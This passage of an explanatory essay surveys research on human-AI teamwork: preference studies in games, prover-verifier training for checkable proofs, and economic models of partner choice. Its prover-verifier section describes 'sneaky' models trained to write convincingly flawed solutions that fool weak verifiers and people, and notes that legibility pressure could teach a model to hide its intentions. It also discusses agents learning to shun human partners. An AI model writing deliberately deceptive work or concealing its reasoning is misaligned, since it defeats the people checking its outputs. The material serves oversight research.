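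Four years later, Siu, Peña and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict such ratings (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). They had a range of Hanabi agents play with each other, then tested eight of them with 241 people. A person's score with an agent only weakly predicted how much they liked it. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated programs, and how often it made moves that looked plainly good or bad. A plainly bad move would be discarding a card the agent knew was playable.

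Siu and colleagues suggest that training should reward a high score and also discourage moves that people would see as irrational. This could lower scores somewhat, since the best move will sometimes look wrong.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a sharper conflict between score and preference. In their game, a person and an agent chase moving targets worth different numbers of points, and the points go to a shared total. Each of 287 participants played with two of five agents and chose a favourite, first with one number of targets on the screen and then with another. The table shows how often people preferred each agent to the one they compared it with:

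| Agent | What it does | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also keeps to the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Leaves the person's targets alone and pauses between its own | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Leaves the person's targets alone and takes the least valuable ones first | 67% | 44% |

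When there were few targets, the Ignorant agent produced the highest team score of the five agents but was the least popular. It often took a target the person was already chasing. The gap between the person's score and the agent's helped predict which agent the person would choose, but neither score did on its own. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded scoring below the agent more than scoring above it.

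The Omit agent shows that a capable agent can sometimes both play well and be liked. It used the same planning method as the Ignorant agent but left out the targets the person was about to reach. Its team score was a close second with few targets and slightly higher with many, though not significantly so. People did not simply want a weaker partner. They chose the Delay agent, which slowed itself down to narrow the gap in scores, only about half the time.

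People's preferences can also depend on how much control they have over the agent. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent whose behavior a person could adjust. During training, the agent received extra rewards or penalties for putting onions in the pot, filling dishes and delivering soup. The sizes of these rewards and penalties changed at random from game to game and were part of the agent's input, so it learned to behave differently for each combination. Afterwards, a person could change the same settings to encourage or discourage each task.

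With the controls hidden and set to neutral, this agent scored higher than a self-play agent in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. In a second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent. They could set the first version's habits, could see but not change the second's, and could not see the third's. When they then chose a partner for a final round, they were most likely to choose the version they could control, after allowing for differences in score.

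Most of the gain in predictability came from seeing the settings. People rated the version with visible, fixed settings about as predictable as the one they controlled, and both much more predictable than the version with hidden settings. Displaying the settings gave people information they would otherwise have had to learn by watching. People also found the version they controlled more effective and more enjoyable than the one with fixed settings.

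Score still mattered a good deal. One extra soup per round raised enjoyment about as much as giving people control of the settings instead of hiding them. But people did not always choose the highest-scoring settings for their last round. In three kitchens, they favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some points for a partner that sticks to one job. People also expected the agent to follow the settings. When it seemed to depart from them, they rated it as less effective and less enjoyable, and the drop was larger if they had chosen the settings themselves.

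## Written work that a weaker checker can follow

A person who can see an agent's settings knows roughly what it will do next. When a language model produces a finished solution, legibility instead means that she can check whether the solution is right, even though she often can't solve the problem herself.

Models now solve long-standing open mathematical problems, and people struggle to check the results. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites mathematicians who find such proofs hard to interpret, too concerned with trivial details and "not written for humans". Checking is even harder for non-experts, according to *LeanPRM* (2026).

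### Why correct solutions can be hard to check

Developers commonly train a model to reason by having it write out its working and rewarding it based only on whether the final answer is right. This training favours muddled working over clear working if the muddled working leads to the right answer even slightly more often.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that began to solve each school mathematics problem in several ways within one solution. The solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors with this model's work as with that of a less heavily trained one. Their accuracy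 fell most on questions that the model often got wrong, where readers most need to be able to check its work.

A model's written reasoning can also become too vague to check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning, gave the rest to a second model, and tested whether it reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question. If it did, the reasoning was sufficient by itself. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. In puzzles about flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, for example, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that showed none of the intermediate grids.

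### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between two language models. The prover writes solutions, and a much weaker verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover's initial training took about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. Depending on its instructions, the same prover must either solve the problem (the helpful role) or write a solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer (the sneaky role).

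Training alternates between the two models:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the prover practises both roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
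3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round.

Without the sneaky role, the prover could raise its scores with tricks, such as a confident tone. Once sneaky solutions use the same trick, it no longer separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the verifier has to learn something else.

Ideally, the game would produce solutions that are checkable, which requires two properties:

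- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or avoid accepting incorrect ones by rejecting everything, but either way it would fail at the other task. "Correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one.

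Kirchner and colleagues prove a link between the game and these properties. Let v be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Let q be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r must satisfy

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

So a solution that suits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that suit it, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. The verifier has zero loss only if it scores every correct solution it receives 1 and every incorrect one 0. The theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then responds as well as possible. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The main step in the argument is that if the verifier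 accepted even one incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would incur a loss.

The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. A perfect judge could do this, but a small network may not. The theorem therefore does not show that a weak checker can judge hard work, or that training will find the equilibrium.

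The reward that worked best in practice breaks the theorem's first condition. It compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. Suppose four solutions get scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2, so the average is 1:

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Incorrect | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
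| Incorrect | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but the verifier rates it unconvincing, so the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for an incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that met the theorem's conditions, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

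The verifier's size mattered too. When it was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

### How well people could judge the solutions

In the main human test, 75 judges gave nearly 16,000 verdicts. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper, and they saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. As the rounds went on, the judges became faster and more accurate with the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover now solved far more problems.

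Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and got all the arithmetic after that right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

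The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker, because it comes from a pilot study with ten judges, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have hidden part of the decline in the judges' accuracy, while tiredness would have exaggerated it. If the decline is real, people and small verifiers miss some of the same errors. That supports using small verifiers as stand-ins for people, but it also means that the training makes the model good at deceiving people.

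In the main test, judges had to assess the whole solution, but the labels were based only on the final answer. A judge who rejected a nonsensical solution that happened to end in the right number would have been marked wrong. This may explain some of the errors people made with the correctness-only model.

### The legibility tax

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the checkable model answered about 60% of the problems correctly, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The performance lost when a system is also trained to be easy to check is called the legibility tax. Here it was about 20 percentage points, or half of what training for correctness had gained. The chess agents built to suit weak partners had a similar loss of performance in ordinary chess.

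Kirchner and colleagues think their figure may be too pessimistic, because they had the model use the same text to find the answer and to explain it. Trying several approaches helps a model find an answer, but a reader wants to see only the one that worked.

Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that the tax is avoidable. When they added a reward for sufficient reasoning, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same as with the reward for correct answers alone. But their second model was a fairly strong reader, and none of the reasoning was written to fool it. Their test shows whether a reader can recover the answer from the working, which is easier than catching a mistake in it.

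### A separate translator

Kim and Lee train one model, the solver, only for correct answers and then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky version of the translator is told the right answer and writes convincing solutions that reach a wrong answer.

Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, a prover that ever gives a wrong answer fails completeness, however clear its work is. Kim and Lee also replace this correctness requirement with faithfulness, which means that the translator's final answer must match the solver's. The verifier must still accept a translation only when its answer is correct. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of the new game are exactly those in which the translator is faithful and its solutions are checkable.

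When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator must write up a wrong answer. In the game covered by the proof, the translator gets a higher reward if this write-up convinces the verifier. But the reward Kim and Lee actually used turns negative when the translation of a wrong answer is especially convincing.

They tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
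| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The design makes this nearly automatic, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and the translator loses reward for changing it. A program that only copied the answer would have scored 57.0%.

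The low score for the original game is also weak evidence against that method. Kim and Lee's version lost nearly 35 points, far more than Kirchner and colleagues' did, and it used different models, a different loss function and a different training algorithm. It also ended after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Kim and Lee suggest another main cause may be that the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

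The models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Using an even smaller verifier did not visibly improve legibility much. No people judged the translations, so the only evidence that they are easier to check is that samples generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds.

One sample shows how that can go wrong. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and got 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation listed the 42 books and the 126 books, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation listed the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. These steps fit the wrong answer at least as well as the right one, so a reader has to do the addition herself to tell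 which is correct.

Rewriting can work on much harder mathematics if something checks the result. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) is a model trained to shorten proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It cut the length of another system's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49% on average. A rewrite that left out a necessary step, as in the library example, would fail the check. But a short Lean proof may still be hard for a person to read.

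*LeanPRM* uses formal checking to train a verifier that reads only prose. Each step of a written proof is paired with a formal version, Lean checks the formal step, and the result becomes the training label for the prose step. This worked better than the same training with human labels. A verifier that judges each step might be a better opponent for a translator than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

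### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

People seem to find rewritten reasoning easier to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 the least interpretable, below summaries and explanations of it. But a reader can find a text clear and still miss its mistakes. The game also trains a model to satisfy a small verifier, which may not have the same difficulties as a person.

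Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared people and models on competition mathematics. Nineteen students judged whether a model's answers were correct, sometimes seeing only the answer and sometimes also the model's written justification. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on about 150 verdicts, so the difference is about four verdicts and means little. The students could apparently solve most of the problems themselves.

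Models that had to judge an answer immediately, without seeing its justification, were right only 55% of the time, and their agreement with the students was only 0.065 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to about 0.5 when the models could reason first or read the justification. A model can therefore be a moderately good stand-in for a person only when their abilities are similar.

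Zhu and colleagues then used such models as raters on a larger scale. They scored each model by how accurately the raters judged its answers, averaged over correct and incorrect answers and over answers that were easy and hard to judge without a justification. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. Rewriting a solution in a clearer style did not reliably help, and on the school mathematics problems all three styles they tried made the raters less accurate.

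Marking the places where a solution disagreed with other attempts at the same problem did help. It raised the score for all three models tested, on both school and competition mathematics. A translator given only one solution cannot identify these disagreements.

People, however, can benefit from a change in presentation alone. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to look for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Those who read plain text found 73.5% of the errors. Those who could step through the same reasoning as a diagram, with matching colours for each quantity, found 85.6% and were slightly faster. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but training against a small text-reading model would never reveal that a diagram helps.

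A small model may also follow arguments that a person finds strange. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by how they used earlier results. Proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. The study did not look at checking proofs, but if models share habits that people lack, a small model is likely to find AI proofs easier to follow than a person would, especially when the mathematics is hard.

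Researchers have so far tested harder material mostly on models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off a stronger model's reasoning at many points, gave weak models the part before each cut, and averaged how often they could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12 strong models, at 81%, came 11th on this measure, though one of the next most accurate came first.

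On competition mathematics, weak checkers also raised fewer false alarms about the reasoning of models that did well on the measure. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. They suggest the checkers lacked the necessary facts, which clearer steps do not provide. People outside their own field would have the same problem.

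So a small model is a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reader of school mathematics, the only case in which Kirchner and colleagues tested the result of such training with people. Nobody has shown that a small model is a reasonable stand-in for a specialist who spends weeks on a research proof.

### Whether a translation shows how the solver reached its answer

Kim and Lee's translator is told to use the solver's own reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. If the solver guessed, or used a shortcut that works on most problems, the translator could write a clean argument that the solver never made, and that argument would still count as faithful.

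How an author found a mathematical proof may not matter, since the proof is valid either way, and mathematicians routinely leave their failed attempts out of a paper. Similarly, the kind of legibility Kirchner and colleagues study concerns whether a solution is correct, not how the prover reached it. How a model reached its result matters much more when a reader can't fully check that result. Someone who gets medical advice or a business plan from a model may need to know what the recommendation actually depended on, and a well-written justification could hide that.

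The solver's original working is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer either. Yu and colleagues cut their model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. By the end of training, the answer hardly depended on the reasoning on 18 of the 40 tasks, so it was in effect fixed before the model wrote any. A translator cannot recover an explanation that is missing from the working. They also found that rewarding the model for relying on its reasoning made its answer depend on it more, without lowering accuracy.

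A separate translator at least leaves the original working unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure to make a model's own reasoning legible could teach it to hide its intentions. With two models, a developer can keep the raw working for inspection and give the user the translation. She could also test how closely the translation follows the working by altering a step and seeing whether the translation changes. Kim and Lee's measure of faithfulness would not detect a translator that ignored everything in the working except the answer.

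## Whether capable agents gain by choosing partners like themselves

Every method so far, from legible reaching to checkable proofs, assumes that the agent will work with a person. An agent that can choose its partner may do better with one like itself. In Overcooked, two fast agents did better together than one did with a person. In Jones and colleagues' tangram game, two copies of GPT-5 also did better by the end than GPT-5 did with a person, whose proposed labels it often failed to adopt.

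Whether a capable agent gains by choosing partners like itself depends on how their abilities combine. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s.

### When like pairs produce more

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Marriage* (1973) analyzes which couples form when everyone is free to choose. Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He studied work in which one bad part ruins the whole product, and named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

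Suppose two strong agents each succeed at their part of a job 90% of the time, and two weak agents succeed 50% of the time. The four form two pairs, and each pair attempts one job. The table shows how many jobs they can expect to complete:

| | Strong pair | Weak pair | Total, like pairs | Each mixed pair | Total, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners must succeed | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
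| One success is enough | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

If both agents must succeed, a strong partner raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.81 for a strong agent, but only from 0.25 to 0.45 for a weak one. Economists call such skills complements. If one success is enough, a strong partner adds only 0.04 for a strong agent but 0.20 for a weak one, and the skills are substitutes. *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns* (Gola, 2024) summarises the standard result that total output is highest with like pairs when skills are complements and with mixed pairs when they are substitutes. *Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (2026) extends the result for complements to whole firms. If a better workforce adds more to a strong firm than to a weak one, the strong firms end up with the strong workforces.

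The two totals differ by 0.16 in both rows. This is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.5, and the same holds for any two success rates:

like pairs − mixed pairs = (p − q)² if both must succeed, and −(p − q)² if one success is enough

Halving the capability gap, with values of 0.9 and 0.7, would reduce the difference to 0.04, so how partners pair up matters much more when the gap is wide.

In Becker's and Kremer's theories, free choice of partners leads to the highest total output, because partners can divide what they produce. When one success is enough, two strong workers who split their output equally get 0.495 each, and two weak ones get 0.375 each. A mixed pair produces 0.95. The weak worker can attract the strong one by taking 0.42 and leaving 0.53, and both then get more than they would with their own kind.

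Agents that share a joint score have no such arrangement, because a weak partner has nothing extra to offer. A strong agent scores 0.99 with a strong partner and 0.95 with a weak one, so it will choose the strong partner to gain 0.04. The weak agents must then pair with each other, and their score drops from 0.95 to 0.75. Free choice can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones even when mixed pairs would be best overall.

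Being able to divide the output does not always prevent this. In Gola's model, workers also care about how their pay compares with their partner's, some much more than others. A weak worker who strongly dislikes earning less than his partner may pair with another weak worker, even though a mixed pair would produce more, unless the strong partner accepts a smaller share to compensate. Mayer and colleagues' participants minded scoring below their AI partner, so they may have had a similar reason to avoid one that outplayed them.

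### Why different skills can keep people in

So far each partner has had a single level of ability, but real partners with the same overall ability can have different strengths. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, use a simplified version of Kremer's model to show that skills can be negatively correlated within a firm even when they are positively correlated in the population. If a firm hires only people of the same overall ability, those who are better at one task must be worse at another.

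Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a model of the economy on differences of this kind. A firm in their main example needs both coding and writing. Its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

competence = 2 / (1 / average coding + 1 / average writing)

This average stays low if either skill is low. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 in each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 for both skills would be more competent than either person alone but less competent than the pair.

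People have different weak points, but copies of an AI all have the same ones. An AI that scored 9 for coding and 2 for writing would therefore do best with a partner quite unlike itself. Its competence would be about 3.3 with a copy of itself and about 5.2 with the human writer, although she is less capable than the AI when each works alone.

In this example, once the AI's writing score passes about 4.2, the AI does better in a team of two with a copy of itself than with the human writer, although she is still more than twice as good at writing. A larger team of several copies could still use her as its one writer until the AI's score reached about 5.7, which is well below hers.

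Size matters too. Each worker in the model has a coordination score, which determines how well output holds up as a firm grows. The best size for a firm is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

With coders and writers, who score 0.75, this is 6 workers. At 0.95 it would be 34, and above 1 a bigger firm always produces more per worker. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but score 0.97 for coordination. Firms can sell in a very large market or a small one. Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI:

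| The AI's abilities | Where people work |
|---|---|
| About an average person's skill and coordination | All 14 keep their jobs while all-AI firms operate alongside them |
| Better than anyone at both tasks, but no better at coordinating | Coders and writers form human teams in the small market, and coordinators work with AI |
| Coordination above 1, with ordinary skill | One giant AI firm serves the large market. All-human and mixed firms share the small one, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
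| Better at both tasks, with coordination above 1 | Coders and writers still work in the small market, but coordinators do not |

People and AI therefore share a firm when each supplies something the other lacks. For example, a person might coordinate a group of AI copies that are skilled but badly organised. As the AI improves, different people end up sharing firms with it.

Whether people lose their jobs gradually or all at once also depends on whether they were working with AI. In a variant where AI and people cost the same, Imas and colleagues start with a mixed firm and slowly raise the AI's skill. The firm gradually replaces all its human specialists. When people and AI work in separate firms and the AI's coordination is raised instead, all twelve human specialists keep their jobs until the coordination score reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper, and human employment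 falls from twelve to zero at once.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. An especially important assumption here is that people's pay can fall, which is partly why they stay employed in the model. The specialists earn 4.15 before AI arrives, 2.90 alongside the first kind of AI and 0.39 alongside the second. This drop in pay is the same payment from weak to strong that kept the mixed pairs together above, but an agent rewarded only for a joint score gains nothing from it.

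### Willing partners and able ones

Biologists have studied partner choice without wages. Some caterpillars feed ants a sugary liquid, and the ants guard them from predators. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein (1994) called such arrangements biological markets. The partners belong to different classes, and each provides something the other cannot easily get for itself, so neither gains by choosing its own kind.

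In their model, one class offers something of fixed value and the other offers something of variable value. If the second class is much larger and the first can compare offers easily, the first becomes fussy and the second improves its offers. If comparing is hard, another outcome is also stable, in which the first class accepts any offer and the offers stay poor.

Software agents can compare offers with very little effort, so we would expect them to be very choosy when they pick their partners. But people are sometimes the scarce side. If many agents compete for a few customers, or for the attention of a few supervisors, an agent can compete partly by being easy to work with.

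*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) treats continuing or leaving an interaction as a form of partner choice, and reviews consistent evidence that people prefer others who are warm as well as competent. This supports valuing willingness alongside ability, but doesn't show that willingness should count for more. The distinction matters for a slow or inexpert human partner, who may be entirely willing but less able.

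People may also turn down AI partners for reasons unrelated to either quality. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split, even one that left the third with nothing. All 2,234 participants were people, but some appeared on the others' screens as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from getting worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often.

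When a player presented as human faced one opponent presented as human and one presented as AI, 62.9% of that player's two-person deals were with the "human". These deals were no more profitable, as players kept an average of 5.26 points in deals with a "human" and 5.37 in deals with an "AI", a difference that could easily be chance. Describing the AI as acting for a person did not clearly help. So people and AI could end up in separate groups even if every AI agent were willing to work with people.

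### Agents that choose their partners

Partner choice can also make agents more cooperative. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained selfish agents on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. When agents were paired at random, they all learned to defect.

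In the other version, each agent saw what every other agent had done last and picked one to play with, which could not refuse. Defection spread at first here too. Then agents learned to pick recent cooperators, initially to exploit them. This rewarded cooperation because cooperators got to play more often. An agent that three others pick and treat fairly earns 9 points, while a defector that nobody picks plays only the round it starts itself and earns at most 4. Agents next learned to retaliate against defectors, and after about 15,000 rounds of training most of them cooperated, copying their partner's last move.

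Being passed over improved the defectors because they could change their behavior. A slow or inexpert person cannot become as fast as a program, however often agents pass her over, so the same mechanism would only sort partners by ability.

Language models do not seem to seek out partners with personalities like their own. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task and a choice of six possible partners, all described as equal in capability, speed and cost. The partners differed only in a two-sentence personality description. When the model had itself been given one of these personalities, it picked the matching partner in 11.1% of 225 trials, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

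The model mostly matched personality to task, choosing the imaginative partner for creative work and the organised one for almost everything else. It also seemed to favour traits it lacked. It chose the organised partner 69% of the time when it had no personality of its own, but only 29% of the time when it had the organised personality itself.

In 375 trials, the model never chose the warm, cooperative partner who readily adopts other people's suggestions, which is discouraging for human partners. This partner was also described as reluctant to disagree, and that may have counted against it. Still, the model apparently gave no weight to how easy a partner would be to work with. All the candidates were supposedly the same AI, so the experiment could not show a preference for AI over people.

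*AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that language models choose product descriptions and papers written by language models over human ones more often than people do, and warned of discrimination against people in general. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no sign that models favour their own writing in particular. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The reanalysis's author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has an interest in the answer. These studies tested choices between texts, not partners, but an agent that hires from written profiles might pass over a person because of how she writes.

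Speed may put people at a bigger disadvantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for restaurants and building contractors. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. If that ratio applied to a choice between two offers, the first would win 91% to 97% of the time.

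Every seller in that market was an agent. A person answering by hand would nearly always lose to a faster agent, even if no agent was biased against people. This seems fairly easy to fix, since the buyer's agent could wait a set time and then compare all the offers it had received.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

Two studies come closer to asking whether a model prefers AI when a person is available. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models ten past predictions by a human expert and by an algorithm. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The table gives approximate results for a typical task, calculated from the researchers' regressions:

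| Models | Bet on the stronger predictor when it was the person | When it was the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| January 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| January 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on the algorithm even when it did no better than chance. By 2026, models mostly bet on whichever candidate had the better record, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was borderline significant (p = .06). The bias has largely gone in this setting, but a model that picks the stronger candidate will still choose a capable AI over a less capable human.

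*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how a person's enjoyment of a task affects whether a manager assigns it to her or to an AI. The managers were 800 people and 21 language models. The study gave them the expected accuracy of both the human worker and the AI, and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with her usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

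People were willing to give up some accuracy for the worker's enjoyment. On average, 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy, so a worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI got the task if she would enjoy it about 35 points more than her usual work. In a second experiment, making up for one point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment on low-stakes tasks and 6.1 on high-stakes ones.

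Most of the models also traded accuracy against the worker's enjoyment, but their choices depended on the stakes much more than people's did. When little was at stake, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When a lot was at stake, 19 gave it less, and five never chose the less accurate worker because she enjoyed the work. A person working with such models would keep the pleasant minor jobs but lose the important ones as soon as an AI did them slightly better.

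In each study, the model bet on a prediction or handed over a task. It did not have to work with whoever it chose, so a partner's confusing signals or slow replies would not have hurt its results. No published experiment appears to have let an agent choose between a person and another AI as its own teammate, or to have varied their speeds. It is easy to derive an incentive to avoid slower partners, but it is unknown how strongly today's agents would act on it.

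### How the mix of partners decides which convention wins

Training can change the incentive. Suppose an agent can learn one of two conventions. A private one, which AI partners know and people don't, pays 10 points a game with an AI and 2 with a person. A legible one pays 8 with either. If a share h of the agent's partners are people, the averages are

private = 10(1 − h) + 2h = 10 − 8h

legible = 8

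The legible convention wins once h is above one quarter. The last column of the table is for an agent that can tell its partners apart and use the right convention with each:

| Share of people | Private | Legible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

The break-even share depends on how much legibility costs:

break-even share = (private with AI − legible) / (private with AI − private with people)

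If better training raised the legible convention's payoff from 8 to 9, the break-even share would fall from a quarter to an eighth. Research that reduces how much performance agents lose by being legible therefore also reduces how many people a training pool needs.

If the agent can turn partners down, one that uses the private convention learns to avoid people, because it scores 10 with an AI and 2 with a person. If people's share of its partners falls from 40% to 10%, the private convention averages 9.2 and beats the legible one, which would have scored higher under the original mix. The agent then has even less reason to learn another convention.

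An agent that already uses the legible convention gets 8 with every partner, so it has no reason to avoid people. It would not gain by switching alone, because its AI partners would not know the private code. But agents that train together can switch together, and if they are free to play only with each other, they can all go from 8 to 10. A small incentive to play only with each other, such as people taking longer over each game, could be enough to start the switch.

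### What designers can change

The most direct remedy is to assign partners. If designers fix the share of human partners at 40%, the agent cannot lower it, and the legible convention keeps its lead. But assignment also removes any benefits of free choice. Where both partners must succeed, mixed pairs finish fewer jobs than like pairs. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents also learned to defect when they could not choose partners, though defection should not arise when partners share a score.

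Which partners an agent is assigned matters most while it is still learning. If its policy is fixed after release, turning people away cannot bring back the private convention, but it would still leave those people without a partner.

Designers can also raise the share of people in the training pool, or of the behavioural clones and half-trained agents that stand in for them. If only 10% of games are with people, designers can get the same effect by giving those games more weight, but each would have to count more than three times as much as an ordinary game to push the weighted share above a quarter. This makes the agent easier for people to understand, but gives it no reason to choose a person as a partner. With stand-ins, it also works only to the extent that the private convention confuses them as much as it would confuse a real person.

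Complementary roles do give an agent a reason to choose human partners. Suppose a person contributes something no AI partner can, worth 3 extra points a game. With a person, the agent then scores 11 using the legible convention and 5 using the private one, while its best score with an AI is still 10. It would choose people and be legible to them without anyone forcing it to. The contribution has to be worth more than 2 points to have this effect, and Imas and colleagues' model suggests that it will shrink as AI improves. Designers could preserve the contribution by withholding an ability from the agents, but then people would be needed only because someone had arranged it.

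The remaining option is to reward the agent for how well the person does. Suppose a person scores 1 when she has to work alone, and the agent's reward is its own score plus w times hers:

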